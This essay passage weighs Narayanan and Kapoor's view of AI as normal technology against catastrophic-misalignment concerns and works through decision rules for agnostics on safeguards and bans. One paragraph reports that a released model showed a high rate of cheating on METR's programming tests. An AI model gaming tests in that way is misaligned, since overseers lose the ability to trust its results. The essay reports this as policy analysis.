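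Supporting open releases doesn't fit their own standard, which is that policies should remain helpful, or at least not harmful, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. Most of their other proposals meet the standard, including whistleblower protection, mandatory reports of AI failures, early warning systems and more money for research on risks. Both alarmists and optimists could support these.

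Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the matter. A probability can be useful before a question is settled, as it was then, but the astronomers' 2% came from measurements and nobody's figure for AI does. An important difference, which the comparison leaves out, is that astronomers can study an asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas companies learn about very capable AI largely by building it.

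They also expect companies to catch misbehavior early, because an AI has to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot stole paperclips, they say, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. But OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its high rate of cheating in METR's tests. Although cheating on a programming task is much less serious than theft, the example shows that a company may release a useful product with a known fault.

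Other critics object to making resilience the main goal. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Resilience would be useless after an extinction, but better defended computer networks might help prevent one. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035 but should instead ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

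Narayanan and Kapoor are agnostic about the probability of catastrophe, but they think AI is a normal technology, and most of their advice comes from that view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated the view that September and explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between it and AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress.

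### Whether an agnostic can stay neutral

A permissive decision rule allows an agnostic to either support or oppose restrictions. But companies are already building more capable AI, and they will continue if agnostics do nothing. Agnostics can test whether they are neutral by imagining that a worldwide ban were already in force. Someone who would keep that ban, and would also leave companies alone today, is favoring whichever policy is already in place. Someone who would lift the ban must think building is better than not building, and should be able to say why.

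Governments can also prepare to act before deciding whether to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a 2026 statement in which staff at the main Western AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress. Someone who is unsure whether a slowdown is needed could still want the option of one.

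The value of preparing is clearest at the bottom of the agnostic's range, where the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the safeguard isn't yet worth its cost. Suppose later evidence has a 5% chance of putting the risk at 20% and a 95% chance of putting it near zero. If the risk turns out to be 20%, the safeguard will prevent an expected loss of 10 points and cost 2, for a gain of 8. Being able to adopt it then is worth 5% of 8 today, or 0.4 points, and more if the risk is higher. So if preparing costs less than 0.4 points and the evidence comes in time, preparing is better than doing nothing at every probability from 1% to 50%, and therefore under all the decision rules above.

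Agnostics should also be able to say what would change their minds. Someone whose credences range from 0 to 100% can't, because no evidence will narrow that range. Credences of 0 and 100% stay where they are, and the credences in between still fill the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia, and some philosophers conclude that total ignorance is never a reasonable state of belief.

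Evidence can still move a range of 1% to 50%. Evidence ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would change the range to 9% to 91%. The new range is wider, but all of it is above 4%, so the agnostic would no longer doubt that a safeguard that breaks even at 4% is worthwhile. Evidence only about four times as likely if catastrophe is coming would be enough to lift the whole range above 4%, while bringing it all below 4% would take evidence 24 times as likely if catastrophe isn't coming. The ban that breaks even at 26% is easier to rule out than to justify. Putting the whole range above 26% would take evidence about 35 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, but putting it all below 26% would take evidence only about three times as likely if it isn't.

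An agnostic with this range should therefore be fairly willing to adopt a cheap safeguard but reluctant to adopt an expensive ban. Good behavior by present systems gives them little reason to drop the safeguard, because results from those systems may not carry over to superhuman AI. If they think there is more than an 8% chance that none of the results carry over, no number of successful tests can bring the top of their range below 4%.
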